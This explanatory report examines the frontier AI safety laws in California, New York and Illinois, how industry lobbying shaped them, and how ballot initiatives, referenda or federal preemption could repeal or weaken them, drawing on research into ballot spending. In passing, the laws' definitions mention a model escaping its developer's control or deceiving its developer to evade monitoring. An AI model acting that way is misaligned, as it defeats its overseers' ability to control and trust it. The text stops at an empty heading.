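# Could Frontier AI Safety Laws Survive Industry-Funded Ballot Campaigns and Repeal Efforts?

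## What do the frontier AI laws require, and who opposed them?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry can pay for ballot campaigns, lobby legislatures and press Congress to override these laws. Whether the laws survive depends partly on how much they demand, and of whom, since that determines what a company would gain by getting rid of them.

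A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The three states count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it, including later fine-tuning. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train such models, according to the bill's author in *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

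All three laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover bias, deepfakes or lost jobs.

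States acted first because Congress did not. Few technology bills leave committee there, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote California's bills, complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" on technology, Legal Dive reported. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests," according to the Springfield Business Journal. California also had many of the companies within reach, with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI firms in the state by Governor Gavin Newsom's count.

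### The three laws side by side

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. As of early December 2026, only California's law is binding.

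The details below come from the texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
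| Companies with the full set of duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who handle safety risks | None in the act | Yes, for employees who handle safety risks |
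| Independent audits | No duty | No duty | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
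| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except framework and audits |

Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new release (intended uses, languages, restrictions), report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies above the revenue threshold must also write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide a model has become dangerous, what they do then, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, and how they manage risks from models they use only internally.

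Each company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and it violates the law if it breaks the framework it wrote. None of the three laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. The penalties are for missing documents, false statements, late reports and broken commitments, not for any harm that follows. When SB 53 passed, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, identified five Bay Area companies that it would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It put their combined market value at nearly $5.7 trillion. A $1 million fine is tiny by comparison, though a lawsuit from a state attorney general might matter more.

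The incident reporting requirements are also narrower than they sound. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. One category does not require harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Illinois's one real addition is a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. California has since passed two statutes on auditing, but according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), one sets up a voluntary scheme and the other a registry of auditors, so neither obliges a developer to hire an auditor. Both states' laws provide an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors,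 although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California's.

The states also fund enforcement differently. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. California does not, and its Department of Justice told legislators that it would need about $2 million a year and could not absorb the expense.

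### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, also by Wiener. It applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The bill would have required safety protocols before training began, a means of shutting the model down, and third-party audits, according to the Senate's briefing on SB 53. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

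Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating models by size could give the public "a false sense of security," because a small, specialized model might prove as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that the bill would have held large systems to strict standards even for their most basic functions. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially without action by Congress, provided that it rested on evidence. He then convened a panel of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

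Wiener built SB 53 on that report. He kept the earlier bill's focus on large developers of frontier models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted, but left out the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the new board and liability for harm. Amendments in late August and early September 2025 also removed third-party audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited reports of stolen weights to cases of injury or death, according to a comparison of drafts by the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener's office would not tell the outlet who had asked for which edit. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. He probably signed because the duties were lighter, since SB 53 still sorts models by size, which had been the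 first objection in his veto.

The whistleblower chapter also shrank. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but the final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the cut, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, some would use it unfairly, and that companies had a fair interest in their trade secrets. The outlet concluded that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except where they predict a catastrophe. The exception matters more than the general rule, because the enacted text protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, and such a danger can exist well before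 anyone is hurt.

### Who lobbied, and with what arguments

SB 1047 drew registered opposition from 165 companies and organizations. The Senate's briefing on SB 53 lists eight opponents, all business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. It also lists nearly fifty supporting organizations, including the state labor federation, the California Democratic Party and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The two counts of opponents come from different records, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

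The companies that the laws cover took different positions. Anthropic gave SB 1047 guarded support, and it later endorsed SB 53 after giving Wiener technical help on the bill. Meta called the new law "a positive step." Google took no public position. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that met federal or international frameworks as compliant with state rules. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reported that the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed SB 53. A company can therefore stay silent on a bill, or praise it, while its trade association works against it.

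The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future lobbied Governor Hochul to bring New York's RAISE Act into line with SB 53. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future's donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI and the super PAC got most of what they wanted when the act was rewritten after passage. Later, when Illinois took up SB 315, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, including its audit requirements, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

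Supporters made a modest case for SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, argued that the bill mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised and to show that they were doing it. Thomas Woodside of the same group called the reporting duties "evidence-generating policy," arguing that legislators do not yet know which harms will occur and should first collect the facts that a later, stricter law would need. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the same dilemma, in which acting early risks locking in bad rules and acting late leaves people exposed. On the free-market side, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Wiener warned the companies that a disaster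 without any law in place would bring a far harsher reaction.

The opponents' arguments changed between the two bills. Against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and others warned that liability would crush small companies. Against SB 53, they complained, mostly in private to Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

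The dispute in Illinois was over audits. Republican senator John Curran said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Legislators then tightened the qualifications, partly at Anthropic's request, but TechNet's representative still objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, Capitol News Illinois reported. That was a fair description of AI auditing in May 2026. The statute addresses the objection only in part, by delaying the first audits until 2028 and having auditors check a company largely against its own framework.

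The industry's best argument, and the one most likely to matter later, is that state laws create a patchwork of rules. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot sensibly build a different version for each state. Each new state law adds its own definitions, deadlines and filings for the same product. In practice, the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, including people who could not vote for its legislature. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers went further and suggested that state AI bills risked breaching constitutional limits on how states regulate interstate commerce, according to the news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Even Anthropic, while endorsing SB 53, said federal standards remained essential to avoid a patchwork.

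The state laws are not yet much of a patchwork, because California, New York and Illinois share almost all their definitions and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard. The remaining differences, such as whether an incident report is due in 15 days or 72 hours, cost a company with more than $500 million in revenue very little. The statutes also leave room for a national rule. Agencies in California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, and Illinois extends this to its whole act if the federal standard also requires audits. The argument that state laws create a patchwork would be stronger if a dozen more states passed laws that did not match. Its weakness is that a single national rule is not an alternative to state law until Congress writes one.

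### Repeal, weakening and displacement

A frontier AI law could fail to survive because it is repealed or because it is weakened, and "rollback" covers both. Legislators or voters can repeal a statute. Weakening leaves the statute in force but with changes such as a longer deadline, a smaller fine, a higher revenue threshold or a later start date. New York weakened its law before it had taken effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March 2026 amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

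Some amendments are hard to classify as either updating a law or weakening it. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Raising the computing threshold might keep the law focused on the leading companies as training runs grow, or it might exempt one of them.

Displacement removes a law's effect without changing its text. If Congress preempts state rules on frontier models, SB 53 will stay in the California codes, but the attorney general won't be able to enforce the preempted parts. The statute already provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law."

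## By what routes can a state law be repealed or rewritten?

A state legislature can repeal a law it passed, and in about half the states voters can also repeal it by petition and ballot. Of the three states with a frontier AI law, only California gives voters a power broad enough to cover AI regulation. Article IV in the California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California* (2017) gives lawmaking power to the legislature, but "the people reserve to themselves the powers of initiative and referendum." A company that loses in the California legislature can therefore take the issue to voters, and it can write the proposed law itself if it uses an initiative.

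| Route in California | What starts it | What passes it | Can the legislature later change the result alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | A legislator | A majority of each house and the governor's signature | Yes |
| Referendum | Signatures equal to 5% of the last vote for governor, within 90 days of enactment | A majority of those voting | Yes |
| Initiative statute | Signatures equal to 5%, within 180 days | A majority of those voting | Only if the initiative allows it |
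| Initiative constitutional amendment | Signatures equal to 8%, within 180 days | A majority of those voting | No |

### Repeal by the legislature

SB 53 is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can amend or repeal it with an ordinary bill. Such a bill needs 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly, 21 of the 40 in the Senate and the governor's signature. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Xavier Becerra, the Democrat elected in November 2026 to succeed him, will then decide which bills to sign.

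Full repeal would require many legislators to reverse themselves. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, records final votes on SB 53 of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Even if every Assembly member who did not vote had joined the opponents, a repeal in that Assembly would have needed 20 of the 59 supporters to switch sides. Voting for a bill that only moves a deadline or raises a threshold would be a much smaller reversal for those supporters.

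### The referendum

Sponsors of a referendum in California have 90 days after the governor signs a bill to file their petitions. According to the California Secretary of State, they must first get an official title and summary from the attorney general, who can take up to 10 of those days to write them. They then print petitions, collect signatures from registered voters and file them with county officials. They needed 546,651 valid signatures, a number based on the 2022 vote for governor.

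The counties have eight business days to count the signatures without checking them. If this raw count reaches the required number, the law stops having effect as soon as the Secretary of State notifies the sponsors and the counties. Officials then start verifying a random sample, which can take another 30 business days, so the law is suspended before anyone knows whether enough signatures are valid. The suspension lasts until the petition fails, the sponsors withdraw it or voters choose to keep the law.

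A referendum vote can be a long way off, because California referenda have appeared only on general election ballots since 2011. A law signed in October 2028 would wait until November 2030 for its vote. The state's 2020 ban on selling flavored tobacco did not go before voters until November 2022. A company that expects to lose the vote might still pay for a referendum to delay the law. Sponsors can also challenge only part of a law, and the rest then takes effect on time, under Article II, section 10 in Justia's *California Constitution*.

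Petitions that reach the ballot have often succeeded. The Secretary of State lists 96 referendum petitions from 1912 through 2024. Of these, 42 failed to qualify and sponsors withdrew two. Voters decided the other 52 and overturned the law in 30. The ballot now asks voters to choose between "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law", so they no longer have to work out whether a yes vote supports the law or the petition against it.

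Counsel Stack's *California Constitution* lists the laws that Article II, section 9 exempts from referendum: laws calling elections, laws providing for taxes or the state's usual running expenses, and urgency statutes. An urgency statute takes effect immediately because the legislature has declared it necessary for public peace, health or safety. Legislators must state the supporting facts in the bill and pass it by two-thirds of the full membership of each house, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. SB 53 received enough votes in both houses, but it has no urgency clause, so it was open to a referendum.

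No one petitioned for a referendum on SB 53 in the 90 days after Newsom signed it, a period that ended at the end of December 2025. Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* lists the measures filed as of April 3, 2026, and none is a referendum on SB 53. In June the California Secretary of State (2026) certified 14 measures for the November ballot, of which nine were initiatives, five were placed by the legislature, and none was a referendum. A petition could have blocked SB 53 for most of 2026, but AI companies probably saw little reason to pay for one against a law that mostly required what they had already promised to do.

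The referendum could still affect later changes to SB 53, because each amendment is a new statute with its own 90-day petition window. If the legislature added mandatory audits in 2027, developers could petition against the audits and suspend them until November 2028, while the original law stayed in force. Supporters of SB 53 could do the same to a bill that repealed it. Legislators on either side could prevent a referendum by passing their bill as an urgency statute, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

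### The initiative

Voters can repeal or replace SB 53 by initiative at any later general election. The next one is on November 7, 2028.

An initiative must deal with a single subject. Its sponsors send the text to the attorney general, who writes a title and summary, and they then have 180 days to collect signatures. Once they report a quarter of the required number, the legislature must hold hearings on the proposal, but it cannot edit the text. The counties make a raw count and check a random sample. The petition succeeds if the sample projects more than 110% of the required valid signatures and fails if it projects less than 95%. If the projection falls in between, the counties must check every signature. The measure formally qualifies 131 days before the election, which is June 29 in 2028.

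Few proposals complete these steps. According to Ballotpedia, 70 of the 617 initiatives filed in California for the elections from 2010 to 2024 qualified for the ballot. That rate is a poor guide to what a rich sponsor could do, since filing costs little and many who file cannot pay people to collect signatures. Supporters of stricter rules can also use the process. One proposal for 2026 would have created a California AI Safety Commission with the power to license new AI capabilities, but it did not reach the ballot.

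An industry sponsor could propose either an initiative statute or a constitutional amendment. A statute could repeal SB 53 or replace it with something milder, such as a rule that any developer meeting a federal standard has met California's. An amendment needs signatures equal to 8% of the vote for governor, rather than 5% for a statute, but it would override every conflicting state statute, including future ones. It could, for example, bar the state from regulating how companies develop AI models. Legislators could undo it only by sending voters another amendment, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

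### How voters can lock in a weak law

Under Article II, section 10(c) of the constitution, the legislature can amend or repeal an initiative statute only if voters approve the change, unless the initiative itself allows changes without their approval. Many initiatives include a clause letting legislators make changes that further the initiative's purpose. Ballotpedia describes legislators as free to make such changes, but the constitution does not require initiatives to allow them.

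The rule protects whatever text voters approved, so a later legislature would find it as hard to strengthen an initiative with low safety standards as to weaken one with high standards. An industry-written initiative could therefore do more damage than a repeal. After a repeal, the legislature could pass a new safety law the next year. But if an initiative replaced SB 53 with lighter duties, legislators would have to persuade voters to reverse themselves before the old duties could be restored.

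Sponsors can also make the requirements for amendment almost impossible to meet. Proposition 22, the 2020 initiative in which ride-hailing and delivery companies wrote their own rules for drivers, required seven-eighths of each house to approve an amendment, or 70 Assembly members and 35 senators. Six senators could therefore block any amendment.

California's limits on amending voter initiatives still leave the legislature some room to act. In *People v. Kelly* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that the legislature had improperly amended a 1996 medical marijuana initiative when it capped the amounts patients could possess. But the court also said that legislators may act on matters that an initiative neither specifically authorizes nor prohibits. If an industry initiative dealt only with safety frameworks, the legislature could probably still pass a law on, say, whistleblowers. A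 careful drafter would try to prevent this by declaring the initiative the only state law on frontier model safety. Voters can always replace one initiative with another, if someone pays to put it on the ballot.

If voters keep a law that opponents have challenged by referendum, section 10(c) still lets the legislature amend or repeal it in the ordinary way. Surviving a referendum in 2026 would have given SB 53 a public endorsement but no legal protection.

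### Two measures on the same ballot

Safety groups and AI companies could each put an initiative on the 2028 ballot, and voters could approve both. If two approved measures conflict, the provisions of the one with more yes votes prevail under Article II, section 10(b). Many sponsors add a competing-measure clause so that the measure with more votes cancels all of its rival, not just the parts that conflict.

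Two initiatives on California's November 2026 ballot contained such clauses. A health workers' union had sponsored a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, and the tax's opponents qualified the two initiatives against it. According to Ballotpedia News (2026), the measure with more votes would prevail "in its entirety" over any other measure on such taxes.

Suppose that in 2028 a safety group's Measure A adds yearly audits and a fund for whistleblowers to SB 53. An industry-backed Measure B cuts the duties back to a short annual statement and carries a competing-measure clause. The votes, all invented, come in like this:

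| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A (stricter) | 7.0 million | 5.0 million | 58.3% |
| Measure B (weaker) | 7.2 million | 5.6 million | 56.3% |

Both measures pass. Measure A has the larger share of the vote, but Measure B prevails because it has more yes votes. Under section 10(b) alone, Measure A would lose its audits, which conflict with Measure B, but might keep its whistleblower fund, which doesn't conflict. Measure B's clause is meant to remove the fund as well. If Measure B had failed, with 6.3 million votes for and 6.5 million against, its clause would have had no effect and all of Measure A would have become law.

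A court might reach the same result without the clause. In 1990 the California Supreme Court ruled on two campaign finance initiatives that had passed on the same day. It held that when rival measures each set up a complete scheme for the same subject, only the one with more votes takes effect, unless the measures show a different intent. Either way, a company facing a strict initiative has a reason to sponsor a milder one as well as campaign for a no vote. Voters who want some regulation of AI may approve both, and the milder measure needs only a few more yes votes than the stricter one to cancel it.

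### What it would cost to reach the 2028 ballot

The number of signatures an initiative needs depends on turnout in elections for governor, and the 2026 election raised it. Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9035* bases the requirement on the last such election before the attorney general issues the petition's title and summary, so a petition titled before the 2026 election keeps the old figure. One initiative, on home loans for University of California staff, got its title in November 2025 and needed 874,641 signatures, or 8% of the 2022 vote for governor. Counties finished checking them in October 2026, too late for that year's ballot, so the measure is eligible for November 2028. A new AI initiative would have to meet the higher figure.

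That figure is not yet official. The Secretary of State has until December 11 to certify the results (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026). Becerra and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had about 13.32 million votes between them in the unofficial count. Five percent of that is about 666,000 signatures, 22% more than the 546,651 that an initiative statute needed in 2026. Eight percent is about 1,066,000. The final figures should not be much higher. *Heck of a Job, California!* (Geraghty, 2026) put the count at 13,386,237 on November 17, with 127,840 ballots still to process. If every one of those ballots included a vote for governor, the 5% requirement would be about 676,000.

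Sponsors have to collect many more signatures than the minimum, because some signers are not registered, sign twice or give the wrong address. Ballotpedia News reported that one campaign for the 2026 ballot filed more than 918,000 signatures and that counties found 78.7% of them valid on average. Sponsors also want to clear the 110% line, since a full check can take the counties another 60 business days and push a measure past the June deadline. The union behind the billionaire tax needed 874,641 signatures and filed more than 1.6 million, according to Ballotpedia News' *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot* (2026).

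The price per signature is harder to estimate. Campaigns hire firms that pay people for each signature, and the rate rises when several petitions compete for the same workers or a deadline is close. The prices of $5, $10 and $15 below are assumptions to show the scale, not quotes from a firm.

| | Initiative statute | Constitutional amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures required | 666,000 | 1,066,000 |
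| Valid signatures needed to pass the 110% line | 733,000 | 1,172,000 |
| Signatures to collect if 78.7% are valid | 931,000 | 1,490,000 |
| Cost at $5 each | $4.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Cost at $10 each | $9.3 million | $14.9 million |
| Cost at $15 each | $14.0 million | $22.3 million |

At $10 per signature, putting a statute on the ballot would cost about $9.3 million before advertising. That is less than 2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that bears SB 53's full duties, but more than nine times the law's maximum fine for a single violation. A company that cared only about the fines would therefore have little reason to spend it. The spending makes more sense for a company that fears what the legislature might add to SB 53 later, because an initiative could block those additions too.

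A safety group without wealthy donors may be unable to raise the same sum. Well-funded sponsors were already common in 2026. By mid-April, committees for and against 17 California measures had raised almost $325 million, according to *Billionaires, Voter ID, Uber, and More* (2026), a report by the election news site IVN. Sponsors can also benefit from a petition that never reaches voters if, before it qualifies, they withdraw it in return for legislation.

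### New York, Illinois and other initiative states

New York has no statewide initiative, and its voters cannot petition for a referendum on a law. The only statewide questions they decide are constitutional amendments already approved by two separately elected legislatures and a few other matters, such as large state borrowing. A company that wants to change the RAISE Act therefore has to persuade the legislature and the governor, go to court or wait for Congress. Any political fight within the state would take place in Albany, where OpenAI and Leading the Future had already won most of the changes they sought.

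Illinois voters cannot repeal or rewrite SB 315 by initiative. Article XIV, section 3 of the state constitution lets them propose only constitutional amendments, and only on "structural and procedural subjects" in the article on the legislature. Petitioners need signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Voters have adopted one such amendment, which cut the size of the state House in 1980. An industry group could petition for a statewide advisory question on whether to repeal SB 315, but the result would not be binding.

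Voter repeal will become an issue again if other initiative states pass frontier AI laws. Michigan legislators introduced such a bill, HB 4668, in 2025, and Utah legislators introduced another, HB 286, in 2026. Michigan's legislature needs three-quarters of each house to amend a law that voters passed by initiative, unless the initiative sets another rule, so a weak AI law passed that way would be nearly as hard to strengthen as one in California. A Michigan petition for a new law also goes first to the legislature, which can adopt it by majority vote without the governor's signature. Utah's legislature can generally amend an initiative statute by an ordinary majority. Utah also exempts from referendum any law that passed with two-thirds of each house, whether or not the law is urgent. Under that rule, SB 53's margins in California would have shielded it from a referendum.

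## Does campaign money decide ballot measures?

An AI company could probably get a repeal of SB 53 onto California's 2028 ballot for about $10 million. It would then have to win the vote, and researchers have disagreed since the late 1970s about how much money helps with that. Nearly all of their data come from California, and they study the Yes and No sides of a campaign separately. The AI industry would be on the Yes side of an initiative to repeal a safety law and on the No side of an initiative to create a stricter one.

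### The early finding that only No money works

For about twenty years, most studies found that heavy spending against a ballot measure tended to defeat it, while heavy spending in favor did little. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010) lists studies with that result from 1979 to 1998.

The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber reached a similar view in the 1990s. *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann, 2005) quotes her rejecting the charge that economic interest groups "buy policy outcomes through the direct legislation process." She found that business groups could use money to defend existing law but had little success buying votes for measures that would benefit them narrowly. Money from citizen groups seemed to work better. Many of the 156 interest groups she surveyed said they backed measures to send a signal to the legislature,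 draw attention to their cause or satisfy their own members. For the same reasons, an AI company might sponsor a measure it expected to lose.

If this finding were right, an industry initiative would pose little threat to SB 53, but a safety group's initiative to strengthen the law would be easy to defeat.

De Figueiredo and colleagues first reproduced the old result using 329 California propositions from 1976 to 2004, controlling for factors such as the type of election and the state of the economy. Each extra $1 million of No spending (in 1982–84 dollars, each worth more than three of today's) was associated with a 4.1% lower chance of passage, while Yes spending had no detectable effect. They then argued that the finding on Yes spending was misleading.

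### Why raw comparisons mislead

Backers of a ballot measure spend less when it is heading for an easy win, because it needs little advertising. They spend more when it is in trouble, especially if they have already paid to get it on the ballot. Donors to candidates often back a likely winner in the hope of influence later, but donors to ballot measures don't have this incentive because passing a measure doesn't put anyone in office who could return the favor.

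The invented figures below show how this affects the data. In them, every $10 million of Yes spending adds 3 percentage points to the Yes vote, and nobody spends on the No side.

| | Yes vote with no campaign | Yes spending | Actual Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 60% | $0 | 60% |
| Measure B | 54% | $5 million | 55.5% |
| Measure C | 48% | $10 million | 51% |
| Measure D | 42% | $20 million | 48% |

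Each $10 million the sponsors spent raised the vote by 3 points, and Measure C passed only because of that spending. But a researcher sees only the last two columns, where the vote falls from 60% to 48% as spending rises from zero to $20 million, so each $10 million seems to lower the vote by 6 points.

Supporters of real ballot measures do spend more when the race looks close. De Figueiredo and colleagues found early Field Poll results for 34 of the 46 initiatives on California ballots from 1998 to 2004. Supporters spent about $250,000 more for each point closer the early race was. Opponents' spending had no clear link to the early polls, perhaps because opponents expect support to fall and wait to see how fast. That would explain why older studies underestimated the effect of supporters' spending but got the effect of opponents' spending roughly right.

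The polls also helped show which initiatives attract more spending. An initiative that would benefit one to three industries attracted about $15.6 million more in Yes spending than one with spread-out benefits. An initiative that would hurt one to three industries attracted about $15.4 million more in No spending. A repeal of SB 53 would be the first type, and a stricter safety initiative would be the second.

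### Attempts to remove the bias

Stratmann could compare counties instead of whole campaigns because viewers in different parts of California see different numbers of television advertisements about the same measure. His data covered 18 measures from 2000 to 2004 in five media markets. He controlled for each county's general tendency to vote yes and each measure's overall popularity, then tested whether a measure did better than expected where its supporters had advertised more.

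A hundred extra Yes advertisements raised the Yes vote in a county by 1.2 percentage points, and a hundred extra No advertisements lowered it by 0.6 points. *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (Stratmann 2006), the later version of the study, concluded that Yes advertising was at least as effective as No advertising, contradicting earlier studies.

In a commentary on the work, *How Much Does Money Matter in a Direct Democracy?*, de Figueiredo (2005) called these effects quite small. The average measure had 428 Yes and 190 No advertisements per county, so a hundred more would be a large increase for either side. But if the effect held steady, 428 Yes advertisements would be worth about 5 points, enough to decide a close race.

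His more serious objection was that Stratmann's model treats a Republican county as equally inclined to pass a tax cut and a tax increase. That is plainly wrong, and campaigns will consider the difference when deciding where to advertise. Stratmann tried to deal with this by using the *Los Angeles Times*'s voting recommendations to sort the measures into liberal and conservative ones. Yes advertising then looked nearly three times as effective per dollar as No advertising. But a county can be conservative about term limits and relaxed about gambling, so the sorting solves only part of the problem. Television also accounted for just 38% of what the groups spent.

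De Figueiredo and colleagues used a different technique, called instrumental variables. The idea is to find something that changes how much people spend but has no other effect on the vote. They chose the size and concentration of an industry's gains and losses, on the reasoning that industries donate but do not vote. They made two further changes to the old approach:

- They dropped the 192 measures that the legislature had put on the ballot, which were usually uncontroversial and cheap. That left 137 initiatives and referenda.
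- They used the square root of spending, so that each extra dollar counts for less as a campaign gets bigger.

The analysis first predicted each side's spending from the industry stakes and some other facts about the measure. It then tested whether the predicted spending, rather than the actual spending, was related to the result. This excludes money that sponsors added because they were losing.

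Both sides' money now affected the outcome. Adding $100,000 to the average Yes campaign of $3.6 million raised a measure's chance of passing by an estimated 1.45%, while adding $100,000 to the average No campaign of $2.4 million lowered it by an estimated 1.93%. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The result depends on how the three researchers judged industry's stakes in each measure. Each researcher scored the measures independently, using official summaries, and they agreed well on five of the six scales but poorly on the sixth. Two students who did not know the purpose of the study scored the measures again, with similar results. The assumption that industry stakes affect votes only through money is harder to check. Voters may dislike a measure because it obviously serves one industry, in which case the method would understate the effect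 of Yes spending.

Two of the study's additional tests gave different results. When the outcome was vote share rather than whether a measure passed, Yes spending had no clear effect across all 137 measures, though it did among those that finished between 35% and 65%. In presidential election years, neither side's spending had a significant effect. The researchers speculated that the national campaign drowned out the ballot measure campaigns. The presidential-year result covers few measures and may be due to chance, but it could matter in California, where the next general election is a presidential one.

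The cleanest evidence comes from Oregon, where in 2008 researchers worked with a political action committee to choose at random which precincts would be mailed its ballot guide. The study had 700 precincts and involved about 18% of the state's households. Because the precincts were chosen at random, the popularity of a measure could not distort the comparison. The guide increased votes for some measures and against others. It did this by changing people's minds, since it affected neither turnout nor the number of voters who skipped a question. The estimates suggest that two initiatives would have passed without the campaign against them.

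That experiment tested one committee's mail in one election, and the researchers left out the larger precincts, which were more Democratic. It measured the effect of a guide, so a company can't use it to estimate the effect of an extra $10 million of television advertising. It does show that ballot campaigns can move voters, including toward Yes.

### Why the No side still starts ahead

If a dollar helps both sides about equally, the No side's advantage must have another source. Most of it seems to come from initiatives losing support during the campaign. In California, they usually lead in early polls and then lose ground, whichever side spends more.

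De Figueiredo and colleagues found that the 16 initiatives in their polling data with more than twice as much Yes money as No money still lost 5 points of support on average, ending just above 50%. The 11 initiatives with more than twice as much No money as Yes money lost 11 points and ended at about 40%. Initiatives that passed had started with an average of 57% support among decided voters. In the full data, 43% of initiatives passed, compared with 70% of the measures the legislature placed on the ballot.

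Campaign spending can overcome weak early support. In 2004, Proposition 64, which limited lawsuits over unfair business practices, had 21% support in an early Field Poll but passed. Proposition 71, which proposed $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, began that year's campaign with 45% in favor and 42% opposed. It won after supporters spent $35 million and opponents spent less than $625,000, too little to exploit the No side's usual advantage. Gerber and the legal scholar Elizabeth Garrett had also found in an earlier study that Yes spending can work when nobody spends against it.

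### California's 2026 ballot

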